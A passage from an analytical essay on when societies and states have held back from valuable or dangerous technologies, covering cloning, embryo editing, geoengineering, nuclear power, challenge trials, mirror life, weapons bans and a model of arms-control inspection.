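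### Human cloning and heritable genome editing

The subject that Baltimore had excluded came back in February 1997, when Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep. Within a year the Council of Europe had opened a treaty against human cloning for signature, and dozens of countries passed bans of their own. Almost every government opposed reproductive cloning, the creation of a cloned baby, and in 2001 France and Germany proposed a global treaty that would have banned only that. The United States and others insisted on also banning cloned embryos for research, and the talks failed. In March 2005 the UN General Assembly instead adopted a nonbinding declaration against all human cloning, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions.

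The United States still has no federal law against human reproductive cloning, yet no verified human clone has been born anywhere. Something besides the law must be holding people back, and one reason may be the danger to the child. Dolly was the only live birth from 277 attempts, and when Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, they transferred 79 embryos and got two healthy babies. A doctor who tried this with women would cause many miscarriages and probably the birth of some children with severe health problems. That is an ethical objection in the ordinary sense, and most doctors would take it seriously even without a law.

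The rival explanation for the absence of human cloning is weak demand and slow returns. Infertile couples could already use IVF or donors. But some demand existed, since several fertility doctors announced cloning plans around 2001, and pet owners now pay about $50,000 for a copy of a dog. The ban has therefore held against real but small demand. Weak demand might have been enough to keep human cloning rare, but it doesn't easily explain why there are still no cloned people.

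Heritable genome editing, which changes the DNA of an embryo and of any descendants, is a harder test because more people want it. It could let parents avoid passing on a disease and, if it ever became reliable, choose other traits. After the gene-editing tool CRISPR appeared in 2012, biologists followed the Asilomar pattern. *Trust in Science* points out that informal talks again led to a published call for a ban on certain uses, and then to a larger conference. In December 2015, that conference concluded that making edited babies would be irresponsible until the procedure was shown to be safe and there was broad agreement in society.

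The Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited human embryos despite the ethical objections, in an attempt to make the children resistant to HIV. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls from these embryos, and a third edited child was born the next year. Scientists around the world condemned him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. China then made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

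He Jiankui's experiment shows that the norm could not stop one determined scientist with his own money, but the case of Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, suggests that it could still stop another. In 2019 Rebrikov said he wanted to implant edited embryos and had a clinic where he could do it. Russia's health ministry called this premature, and he didn't go ahead. Because Rebrikov was able and willing, his case passes the counterfactual test about as clearly as any. A 2020 survey led by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis found 75 countries that prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions, and none that expressly allowed it.

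The restraint still holds in late 2026, but companies are now openly working to end it. NPR (2025) reported that US regulations prohibit editing embryos that could become babies. The main obstacle is a clause that Congress has put in annual spending laws since 2015, which stops the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering applications. Cathy Tie, an entrepreneur, nevertheless started a company in 2025 to edit embryos, first called the Manhattan Project and later Manhattan Genomics. Hank Greely, a bioethicist at Stanford, told Stein (2025) that he thought the technology industry's habit of moving fast was wrong for reproduction because "the things you are breaking are babies." Three professional and industry bodies for gene and cell therapy had also called for a ten-year international moratorium in May 2025.

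Tie's company closed in March 2026, but not because of the law or the call for a moratorium. She blamed a conflict between the founders and started another company, Origin Genomics (Undark, 2026). By September its staff were testing their technique on cells in New York (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*). Another American company, Preventive, has raised about $30 million. He Jiankui is out of prison and says he will resume his work.

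Low demand also explains part of this restraint. Most couples who carry a serious genetic disease can already test several IVF embryos and choose a healthy one, so editing would help only the few who cannot produce a healthy embryo. Enhancement is a larger market, but it is still out of reach because most traits that parents might pay for depend on thousands of genes. If editing many genes at once becomes safe, that will be a stronger test of the restraint.

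### Solar geoengineering

Cloning and embryo editing promised modest gains. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), three case studies by Jeffrey Heninger, looks for restraint where the potential gains were much larger. The largest figures are for solar geoengineering, in which aircraft would spread reflective particles in the stratosphere to cool the planet. Heninger puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, mostly from avoided climate damage. Indirect costs, such as lower solar power output, might be $100 billion a year or less.

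Opponents of solar geoengineering have tried to stop published papers, outdoor experiments and deployment, and blocking each stage hinders the next. Until 2006 climate scientists treated the subject as taboo and published only one or two papers on it a year. That year Paul Crutzen, a Nobel Prize-winning atmospheric chemist, wrote in favour of research, and by 2009 the annual number had passed 50. The taboo was clearly fragile, since one eminent person could break it, but it had lasted for decades and took its supporters almost no effort to maintain.

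Blocking geoengineering experiments took more effort. A British project called SPICE planned to spray a little water through a one-kilometre hose held up by a tethered balloon. Currie recounts in *Geoengineering Tensions* that the funding agency postponed the flight in September 2011, asking for more discussion with the public, while more than 50 campaign groups signed a letter against it. The team cancelled the flight in May 2012, citing a lack of rules for such research and a patent application by one of the investigators. Harvard researchers later planned to test equipment over northern Sweden, until the council representing the indigenous Sámi people objected. Harvard ended that project in 2024.

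The SPICE test could hardly have hurt anyone, but its opponents feared that developing a cheap way to cool the planet would weaken the pressure to cut emissions, a worry known as moral hazard. Currie argues that cancelling such a harmless test also affected scientists whom protesters had never contacted. The field needs costly outdoor trials and specialists from several disciplines, and journals and hiring committees already tend to undervalue that kind of work. A prominent failure gives young researchers another reason to choose a different field.

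The restraint also sustains itself. Opponents justify blocking experiments partly on the grounds that nobody has shown geoengineering to be safe, but the evidence is missing partly because they blocked the experiments. Heninger thinks this lack of evidence is why large countries have not deployed geoengineering. If so, it also weakens his claim that the risks of geoengineering are much smaller than those of unchecked climate change, because he would lack the same evidence.

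The counterfactual test gives a fairly clear result for geoengineering research, since funded teams had experiments ready and gave them up under pressure. The result for deployment is doubtful. The worst damage from warming still lies ahead, and AI Impacts itself finds it unsurprising that nobody has acted yet. Heninger estimates that a single large country would gain only about $10 billion a year, a tiny part of the global benefit. It would also risk a dispute with every country that objected to the change in weather. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the climate. If so, ethical objections aren't needed to explain why none have done it.

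In 2026 the restraint on deploying solar geoengineering still holds, but the restraint on research is weakening. Britain's government set aside about £57 million in 2025 for a programme that includes small outdoor experiments. Stardust, a start-up developing its own reflective particles, has raised $75 million and wants governments as customers (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (Heatmap News, 2026) described a private gathering of researchers, advocates and funders. According to *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026), states and companies increasingly pursue the technology for strategic advantage, while rules lag behind. Tennessee and Florida, however, have banned geoengineering, and the world has yet to decide whether to use it, according to *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology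 Needs Measurement* (Kushnir, 2026).

### Nuclear power

Italy and Germany gave up nuclear power even though the technology already worked. France gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors. Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl accident, and had shut all four of its plants by 1990. In 2011, after the accident at Fukushima in Japan, 94% of Italian voters rejected a plan to start again. Germany's government had extended the lives of its reactors only months before Fukushima, but after the accident it decided to close them all. The German reactors were no more dangerous than before, so the public reaction is the obvious cause of the reversal.

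According to an economic analysis cited by AI Impacts, Germany's closure of about half its nuclear plants raised operating costs by $1.6 billion a year, did $1.8 billion of damage through extra carbon emissions, and caused about 1,100 early deaths a year from air pollution. The benefits of avoiding nuclear waste and accident risk were worth about $0.2 billion.

The American estimate is less direct. Heninger supposes that under better regulation nuclear electricity could cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal. He then moves 20% of the country's electricity, about 800 million megawatt-hours, from coal to nuclear:

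$$800{,}000{,}000 \times \$20 = \$16 \text{ billion a year}$$

The switch would also prevent about 20,000 deaths a year. But coal supplied only about 20% of American electricity by 2022, so nuclear power would have to replace nearly all the remaining coal plants. Replacing natural gas instead, which is now the bigger source, would bring only a marginal direct saving and prevent about 2,000 deaths a year. These lower figures seem closer to what the United States gives up today.

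American opponents of nuclear power never won a national ban, but they stopped individual plants, starting with one at Bodega Bay in California in the early 1960s, while federal regulators kept adding safety rules. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Heninger is unsure whether activists intended the delays and higher costs or whether regulators had no reason to care about getting plants built. Slower growth in electricity demand and rising interest rates also led utilities to begin cancelling orders in the mid-1970s.

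Stopping construction also stopped people from learning how to build reactors more cheaply. In the early years, each doubling of total nuclear capacity had cut the cost per kilowatt by a roughly constant fraction, as still happens with solar panels. From about 1970, costs rose as capacity grew in most countries, though not in South Korea, which kept building and now builds for about a quarter of the American cost. This makes the counterfactual test hard to apply. An American utility that rejects a reactor in 2026 as too expensive is making a commercial decision, but the price is partly a result of objections raised fifty years ago.

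Not all of those objections were ethical. A voter who fears an accident at the local reactor is worried about her own family. Concern for people downwind, or for those who will inherit the waste, is ethical. Anti-nuclear movements made both kinds of argument, and no poll or referendum can separate the two motives.

The restraint on nuclear power is weakening too. Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023 and has not reopened them, but Belgium repealed its own phase-out law in 2025. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) describes how American technology companies have become major backers of new reactors to supply their data centres, and warns that local opposition could still stop the reactors if nearby communities carry all the risk. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* argues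 that the US government is using an AI race with China as a pretext for discarding safety limits.

### Human challenge trials

In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers give thousands of people either the vaccine or a placebo and wait for some of them to catch the disease. In a challenge trial, researchers infect a few volunteers on purpose, and can finish in about two months. Doctors have used the method since 1796, sometimes appallingly. Between the 1950s and the early 1970s, researchers infected mentally disabled children at the Willowbrook school in New York with hepatitis. Outrage over this and similar studies led Congress to pass a law in 1974 that set up institutional review boards, the ethics committees that must approve American research on people.

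The boards are cautious because of how others judge them. A board will face public anger if somebody dies in a study it approved, but it will probably hear nothing if it delays a useful vaccine, because nobody can identify the people who would have lived. Board members don't share in the prestige of a discovery, and they had almost nothing to gain from a faster covid vaccine, though drug companies stood to gain billions of dollars. According to AI Impacts, boards don't have to justify a refusal, and researchers cannot appeal against it.

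Heninger estimates that challenge trials could have brought covid vaccines forward by two months by replacing final trials that took four months. He starts from an estimate that the pandemic cost the United States $10–22 trillion, including 1.1–1.4 million deaths. Spread evenly over 25 months, that gives $0.8–1.8 trillion and about 100,000 American deaths for the two months. A second method, which compares monthly deaths before and after vaccines became available, gives only 20,000 deaths. He then scales up to the whole world and estimates losses of trillions of dollars and hundreds of thousands of lives or more.

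Heninger's estimate of a two-month saving depends on the generous assumption that preparation for a challenge trial would have been complete by July 2020. Scientists must first manufacture the virus to medical standards and find a dose that makes people only mildly ill, which Heninger says normally takes 12 to 18 months and could take as few as eight. If they had started in January, when China published the virus's genetic sequence, eight months of preparation and a two-month trial would have ended in November, when Pfizer reported its results from an ordinary trial. So ethics boards may have caused very little delay in this pandemic, unless the preparation could have gone faster than anyone has managed. Heninger also considers skipping the preparation by exposing volunteers directly to sick people from March 2020. That might have saved six months, but he calls the estimate very speculative.

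Johnson & Johnson, the NIH and a British partnership all tried to set up covid challenge studies. Only the British partnership infected anybody, in March 2021. It gave the virus to 36 unvaccinated young adults to find a suitable dose, but it did not test a vaccine. There was no shortage of volunteers, since the campaign group 1Day Sooner had found 38,000.

Ethical objections have only ever partly held back challenge trials for other diseases. Such trials were indispensable in developing the malaria vaccine R21, according to Asimov Press' *Deliberate Dysentery*. IFP, an American think tank, cites a review of challenge trials from 1980 to 2023 that found no deaths and 24 serious adverse events among more than 15,000 participants. IFP also says American rules still make these trials harder to set up and less commercially attractive. The good safety record is partly due to ethics boards refusing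 the most dangerous proposals, so it doesn't prove that the boards are too strict.

### Who would have collected the gains?

AI Impacts cannot tell whether the incentive in each of these three cases was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion, because it is unsure how much of the value would have gone to whoever used the technology. If a country cooled the planet, most of the benefit would go to people in other countries. A utility that replaces coal with nuclear power saves lives but cannot charge the people it saves. Even the vaccine makers might have gained little from being faster, because governments had ordered hundreds of millions of doses in advance and would still have bought them two months later.

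This is a good reason to doubt that any company resisted a trillion-dollar temptation. It applies less to governments, which routinely spend money on benefits they can't collect themselves, such as those from solar subsidies and obesity research. Germany's leaders answered to the citizens who paid more for electricity and breathed dirtier air, and they closed the nuclear plants with those citizens' support. Of the three cases, nuclear power therefore seems the best evidence that a society will give up something valuable out of fear, though the fears also look most exaggerated in that case.

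### Mirror life

Scientists have also begun to hold back from creating mirror bacteria, which do not exist yet. Many of the molecules of life come in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands. Living things almost always build their proteins from the left-handed form and their DNA from the right-handed one, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should make one. Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules and might not detect a mirror version, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. If it escaped, it might cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and nobody would have a way to remove it from the environment.

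The warning was persuasive because some of its signatories had wanted to build a mirror cell themselves. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had received a government grant to work towards one but gave up the work after studying the risks. Like Mertz, she passes the counterfactual test as an individual, though Mertz had a colleague who was about to do nearly the same experiment and Adamala did not.

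In February 2025 many participants at a meeting for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary signed a call not to create mirror life. Conferences in Paris and Manchester followed, and a UNESCO committee recommended a global moratorium. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells, said nearly everyone agreed that mirror life was "a very, very bad idea". But Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that preventing it is proving difficult.

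Much of the difficulty is deciding where to stop. Individual mirror molecules are not alive and could make good drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, would make such drugs much easier to produce, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Ting Zhu, a Chinese scientist whose laboratory has been working towards a mirror ribosome, has argued against broad limits on this research. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that by June 2026 some scientists were pressing for a ban or at least heavy restrictions.

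Scientists and companies have so far given up very little by not building mirror cells. Chemists can already make many mirror molecules without a mirror cell, and no company has a product that depends on one. A mirror bacterium might also kill the people who made it, so ordinary caution could explain much of the agreement not to build one. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to create mirror life in ten to thirty years. Restraint will be harder towards the end of that period if building a mirror cell is by then a cheap extension of ordinary drug research.

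## Why were some weapons given up and others built?

States have given up several weapons they knew how to make, including some they had already stockpiled, while keeping others that kill far more people. Unlike a biologist who gives up an experiment, a state that gives up a weapon risks an enemy building and using it, so ethical objections ought to have the least influence on weapons.

### Poison gas and bombing from the air

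In 1899 delegates from 26 states met at The Hague and tried to restrict several new weapons. *Declarations Of The Peace Conference At The Hague* lists the ones they agreed to forbid: bullets that expand in the body, projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas, and, for five years, explosives thrown from balloons. The American naval officer Alfred Mahan refused to support the gas declaration. He saw no moral difference between choking soldiers with gas and drowning hundreds of sailors by torpedoing their ship at midnight.

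The *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* covered only projectiles, and it no longer bound any party once a state outside the agreement joined the war. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the French lines, where it killed or injured about 6,000 men. When France and Britain protested, Germany replied that it had fired no projectiles. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a study of past attempts to restrict weapons, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) call this technically correct but point out that Germany had already fired gas shells twice, without effect. Britain released its own chlorine within months, and by 1918 the armies had fired 66 million gas shells. Gas caused about 90,000 of the war's 17 million deaths and had little influence on the result.

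In 1925 the Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons, though many states reserved the right to retaliate. Every major power entered the Second World War with chemical weapons but hardly used them on the battlefield, even while bombing one another's cities. Japan used some gas against China, which had none. Germany murdered people with gas on an enormous scale in the Holocaust, but did not use it against armies that could retaliate with gas.

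The treaty can't be the main explanation, because the United States and Japan had not ratified it. Military calculation seems to explain more. In July 1944, Winston Churchill asked his military planners for a "cold-blooded calculation" of whether Britain would benefit from using gas on Germany, and told them to ignore morality. They advised against it, because Germany would retaliate and gas would not win the war. Scharre and Lamberth reach much the same conclusion about all the major powers. In 1915, however, nobody knew how little gas would achieve, and generals desperate to end the stalemate were willing to try it. Germany also feared that France would use it first, perhaps partly because of mistaken newspaper reports about a French gas shell.

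The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 went further and banned possession. It also closed the gap that Germany had used, by covering any toxic chemical, however it is delivered, unless its owner has a permitted purpose such as medicine or industry. The Trench, a website on the history of chemical weapons, traces this approach to disarmament talks in the 1930s. According to SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats*, 193 states had joined by December 2025, and inspectors had overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles by 2023.

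Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a chemical attack near Damascus killed more than 1,000 people. It did not declare its whole programme, and it used chemical weapons again on several occasions. Its victims, like the Chinese attacked by Japan in the 1930s and 1940s, could not retaliate in kind. The government that replaced Assad's has cooperated with inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW (2026) reported in April that more than 100 sites might have been involved in the programme and that its staff had visited 20. *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) reports that in August they verified the destruction of 42 undeclared bombs. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National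 Security*, warns that the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying such weapons.

Attempts to restrain aerial bombing failed much more completely. The second Hague conference renewed the balloon ban in 1907, but France, Germany and Russia did not sign the renewal. The conference also forbade the bombardment of undefended towns "by whatever means". In August 1914 a German airship bombed the Belgian city of Liège, missed its target and killed nine civilians. Air raids killed about 1,400 people in Britain during the First World War. That was far too few to affect the outcome, but the raids convinced British airmen that heavier bombing could break a nation's morale.

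According to Scharre and Lamberth, Adolf Hitler held back from bombing British cities at the start of the Second World War because he feared that Britain would do the same to Germany. Then German bombers hit central London by mistake one night, Britain retaliated, and the restraint collapsed. Both sides had as much reason to fear bombs as gas, so fear of retaliation can't fully explain why gas stayed in storage. One difference is that air forces expected bombing to win the war. Limits on bombing were also easier to break by accident than a decision not to use gas, because the rule allowed bombing in some places and forbade it in others, and a crew flying at night could rarely hit anything smaller than a city.

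### Biological weapons

By 1969 the United States had an arsenal of germ weapons. The National Defense University's *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* lists the bacteria that cause anthrax and tularemia, several agents meant to incapacitate people, and fungi that destroy wheat and rice. On 25 November President Richard Nixon gave them all up. His *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969) warned of "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" from biological weapons. He promised to destroy the stocks without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return. Time's *Defense* reported that the Pentagon had wanted to keep up with the Soviets but Nixon rebuffed the generals.

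When Nixon gave up germ weapons, he kept chemical weapons as a deterrent, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *United States Policy on Chemical Warfare Program and Bacteriological/Biological Research Program*. That counts against what otherwise looks like the best case of a great power relinquishing a weapon on principle, because the public found both kinds repugnant and Nixon gave up only the kind he thought he could do without. A six-month review had found that germ weapons offered no compelling military advantage, and Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em."

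But the claim that germ weapons were of little use is suspect. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* points out that secret American field trials had demonstrated their power to kill on a mass scale. On this account, Nixon misled other countries to keep them from discovering a "poor man's atomic bomb", which was a shrewd motive but not an ethical one. Earlier presidents also had nuclear weapons to fall back on, yet none of them ended the programme. Public criticism probably affected the timing. The United States was being criticised for spraying herbicides in Vietnam, and in 1968 an Army nerve agent had killed thousands of sheep near a testing site in Utah.

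In 1972 the Biological Weapons Convention banned the development and possession of germ weapons but gave nobody the right to inspect. The Soviet Union signed while building up a new secret programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people and lasted into the 1990s. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people, and the government blamed tainted meat. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who defected in 1992, recalled that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's announcement. Sakharov had thought that Soviet leaders would distrust American restraint on the hydrogen bomb, and they seem to have distrusted it on germ weapons.

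Lewis (2026) argues in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* that germ weapons are easy to make but hard to use, since they may well infect the attacker. Soviet planners evidently thought they were worth the money anyway, so these drawbacks can't be the whole reason the Americans stopped. But the United States didn't restart its programme even after it learned the truth about the Soviet one, which suggests that it had given up something it could manage without.

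### Nuclear weapons

In June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations, the first attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mining onwards, and no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would hand over its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and the controls worked out afterwards. The plan had wide support, according to Lumen Learning's *Nuclear Proliferation*, but the Soviets were ready to veto it in the Security Council.

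One study discussed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* concludes that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. The United States would have been the only country with the bomb during the transition, and the only one that knew how to build it afterwards. Joseph Stalin already had a bomb project and might have refused any plan. The same study contrasts the plan's failure with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the superpowers could agree on because by then each could destroy the other and neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. Under that treaty, five states kept their weapons, and the rest promised not to acquire any and accepted inspections of their nuclear plants.

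Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than most forecasters expected. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. After India's first test in 1974, the CIA said ten more countries had the potential and the incentive to build nuclear weapons. According to Bunk, an American history magazine, only three acquired them after that test: Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa, which later dismantled its six warheads.

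Maas is right that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered, but that count makes restraint sound more common than it was. Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017) finds that 31 countries at least explored a weapons programme, 17 launched one and 10 acquired deliverable weapons. So 14 of the 21 countries that did not acquire deliverable weapons had only explored a programme, and more than half of the 17 that launched one succeeded.

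Conscience was rarely the main reason that countries gave up nuclear weapons or the effort to build them. Sweden is probably the best candidate for an exception. It had the scientists and the reactors, and a campaign led by women in the governing Social Democratic party helped to delay the decision until the project lost support. But Swedish officers also doubted that they could afford the bomb alongside conventional forces, and some expected American help in a war. South Korea and Taiwan stopped under American pressure. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on their soil in return for economic and security assistance, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine has since made that bargain look much worse.

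Secrecy rarely protected states that continued to pursue nuclear weapons. Vipin Narang, a political scientist quoted in MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*, says South Africa was the only state to hide its programme until it had a weapon. A civilian nuclear industry makes a weapons programme even harder to hide. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) argues that such an industry attracts outside scrutiny and gives a country more to lose from sanctions, largely because governments that feared proliferation designed their policies to have these effects. On this view, forecasts of proliferation helped to prevent it, so their failure is not evidence that nuclear weapons were never going to spread.

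Restraint on using nuclear weapons has lasted longer than restraint on acquiring them. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes this partly to a taboo, a shared belief that using them is unacceptable whatever the military case. Fear of retaliation can explain why the United States never used them against the Soviet Union, but she thinks it can't fully explain why it didn't use them in Korea, Vietnam or the 1991 Gulf War, against enemies that had none. Some of her best evidence comes from people who resented the taboo. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the taboo would somehow have to be destroyed.

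Her critics think the belief is weaker than a taboo. T. V. Paul, another political scientist, calls it a tradition that leaders keep up because they worry about their reputation and about setting a precedent. Nuclear weapons may also have been of little use in those wars. Scientists advising the Pentagon concluded in 1966 that battlefield nuclear weapons would bring no decisive advantage in Vietnam and might provoke attacks on crowded American bases. The public doesn't seem to share the taboo. In a survey that Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017, about 60% of Americans approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians, if the alternative was an invasion in which 20,000 American soldiers would die. If there is a taboo, it is mostly among officials, and it hasn't stopped nine governments from keeping about 12,000 warheads.

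### Blinding lasers

Blinding lasers were already a real technology when states banned them in 1995. A Chinese manufacturer was offering a portable one for export that year, and the US Army had been developing its own. The Red Cross and Human Rights Watch campaigned for a ban, and the Pentagon cancelled the Army's weapon in October, shortly before states adopted the treaty.

Scharre and Lamberth note that it isn't obvious why blinding a soldier is worse than killing him. They attribute the ban's success partly to its narrow scope, since it applies only to lasers designed to blind people permanently. Armies may still dazzle an enemy briefly, and they may use laser rangefinders even if these sometimes blind someone by accident. The objection seems to have changed what the Pentagon did, so it passes the counterfactual test, but the Pentagon gave up very little.

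Defining the weapon by its purpose also helped the laser ban last. In 1868, European states banned explosive projectiles lighter than 400 grams to spare soldiers from bullets that burst inside the body. Armies now routinely fire small explosive rounds at vehicles and equipment, which violates the wording, but they still don't commonly use bullets meant to explode inside people. A ban that set a maximum power for lasers would probably have become as outdated as the weight limit did.

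### Horror against military value

Scharre and Lamberth argue that arms control succeeds when states want it and can make it work. States weigh how horrible a weapon seems against how useful they think it is, and usefulness counts for more. Scharre and Lamberth call a weapon horrible if it causes cruel wounds, kills indiscriminately or threatens the political order. To make arms control work, states need a clear line between what is allowed and what isn't, the practical ability to respect that line in combat, and some way to see whether rivals are complying. The number of states whose agreement matters must also be small enough. Earlier bans on similar weapons help too, as the ancient prohibition on poison helped the ban on gas.

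The comparison between gas and nuclear weapons supports the claim that usefulness counts for more than cruelty. Nuclear weapons cause more suffering by almost any measure, yet most states have destroyed their gas and no established nuclear power except South Africa has given up its own bombs. The air war fits as well, since militaries prized bombing and crews could hardly follow the rule that governed it. More recently, most countries joined a 1997 ban on landmines that target people, although the United States, Russia and China stayed out. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, decided to leave the ban. Their governments had come to think they needed mines, even though the weapons were as cruel as before.

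The number of states involved matters less than the theory suggests. The ban on chemical weapons has 193 parties and has held up better than several treaties between Washington and Moscow. A large membership is probably a problem only when many members want the weapon.

The theory's main weakness is that people often learn a weapon's value only by using it. The generals of 1915 overrated gas, and the air strategists of the 1930s overrated bombing, so the explanation has to rest on what decision-makers believed at the time. There are also so many factors and so few cases that someone who knows how a case ended can usually find a factor to explain it.

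In these cases, moral revulsion alone never made a great power give up a weapon it thought decisive. It had more effect on weapons whose value was in doubt. Gas, for example, can still be useful, if only because it forces the enemy to fight in masks, which make it harder to breathe, see and shoot. An army that weighed only military advantage in each battle would sometimes use gas, but most armies never consider it, largely because of revulsion.

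### Inspection and secrecy

Many arms races continue even though both sides would be better off if they stopped. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the usual explanation, fear that the other side will cheat, can't be enough, because a state could remove the other side's fear by letting inspectors in. Inspectors cost almost nothing compared with the $2.7 trillion the world spent on its militaries in 2016. But inspectors who can see whether a state is cheating may also see where its forces are weak.

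Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. An agreement can hold only if the first state expects to lose by cheating:

$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \delta\lambda\,(W - V) - k$$

$\lambda$ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and $\tau$ is the chance that the watcher catches an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. $S$ is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war, which the watcher can offer as a reward for compliance. $W$ is what the cheat could get once armed, $V$ is what it gets if the agreement collapses, and $k$ is the cost of trying. The discount factor $\delta$ is slightly below 1 because gains in the next round count slightly less than gains now. The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is the profit it can expect to make.

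More decisive weapons require closer inspection. Suppose, for illustration, that $\lambda$ is 0.1, $S$ is 5, $k$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is 0.99. If the new weapon is worth 20 to the cheat ($W - V = 20$), the watcher must catch at least 31% of attempts. If it is worth 40, the watcher must catch at least 76%.

Closer inspection also teaches the inspecting state more about the other side's defences. Beyond some point, it would do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the agreement. An agreement is therefore possible only if some level of inspection is close enough to deter cheating but limited enough for the inspected state to allow safely, and sometimes no such level exists.

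The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s avoided this problem. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could keep count and nobody needed inspectors. Limits on aircraft and soldiers would have needed inspections, because a country could quickly turn airliners into bombers and civilians into troops. Britain refused those inspections. The Admiralty admitted in 1932 that some of its stocks had fallen to "a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only while other countries didn't know.

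Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq, which had no banned weapons in the years before the American invasion of 2003 but still obstructed inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide a weapons programme, but he also slept in them. The office that had concealed his weapons also ran his bodyguard. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and captured recordings show his officials discussing the danger. American leaders took the obstruction as proof that he was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war without this trade-off between proving he had no weapons and protecting himself. That may be too strong, because removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998, and some officials would have wanted him gone whatever the inspectors found.

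The evidence from the Cold War is better, because similar negotiations first failed and then succeeded. The superpowers could not agree to freeze their missile forces in 1964, but they limited them in 1972, once satellites could count silos. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 covered missiles that were small and mobile, so satellites weren't enough to verify it. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most secret factories. The two sides settled on less intrusive visits and on a sensor at a factory gate that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

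The Baruch Plan fits this theory well. It needed inspectors throughout the Soviet Union, a very closed country, and what they saw would have helped American planners choose targets. The biological convention fits less well. Germ weapons are easy to hide in an ordinary vaccine plant, so an agreement without inspectors should not have been worth making, and the Soviet Union did cheat. But the theory assumes a state that would arm if there were no agreement, and the United States had already decided against having germ weapons. Bans on use also need much less inspection than bans on possession. An army knows at once when it is attacked with gas, which helps to explain how restraint on gas survived the Second World War even though every side kept stocks of it.

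The chemical weapons ban shows that intrusive inspection can work on a large scale, although the ban is unusual. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification since 1945, but only two major ones covering other weapons: the chemical ban and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that has since collapsed. The chemical inspectors may have an easier job because few governments still want chemical weapons. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of another member it suspects of cheating, but none ever has.

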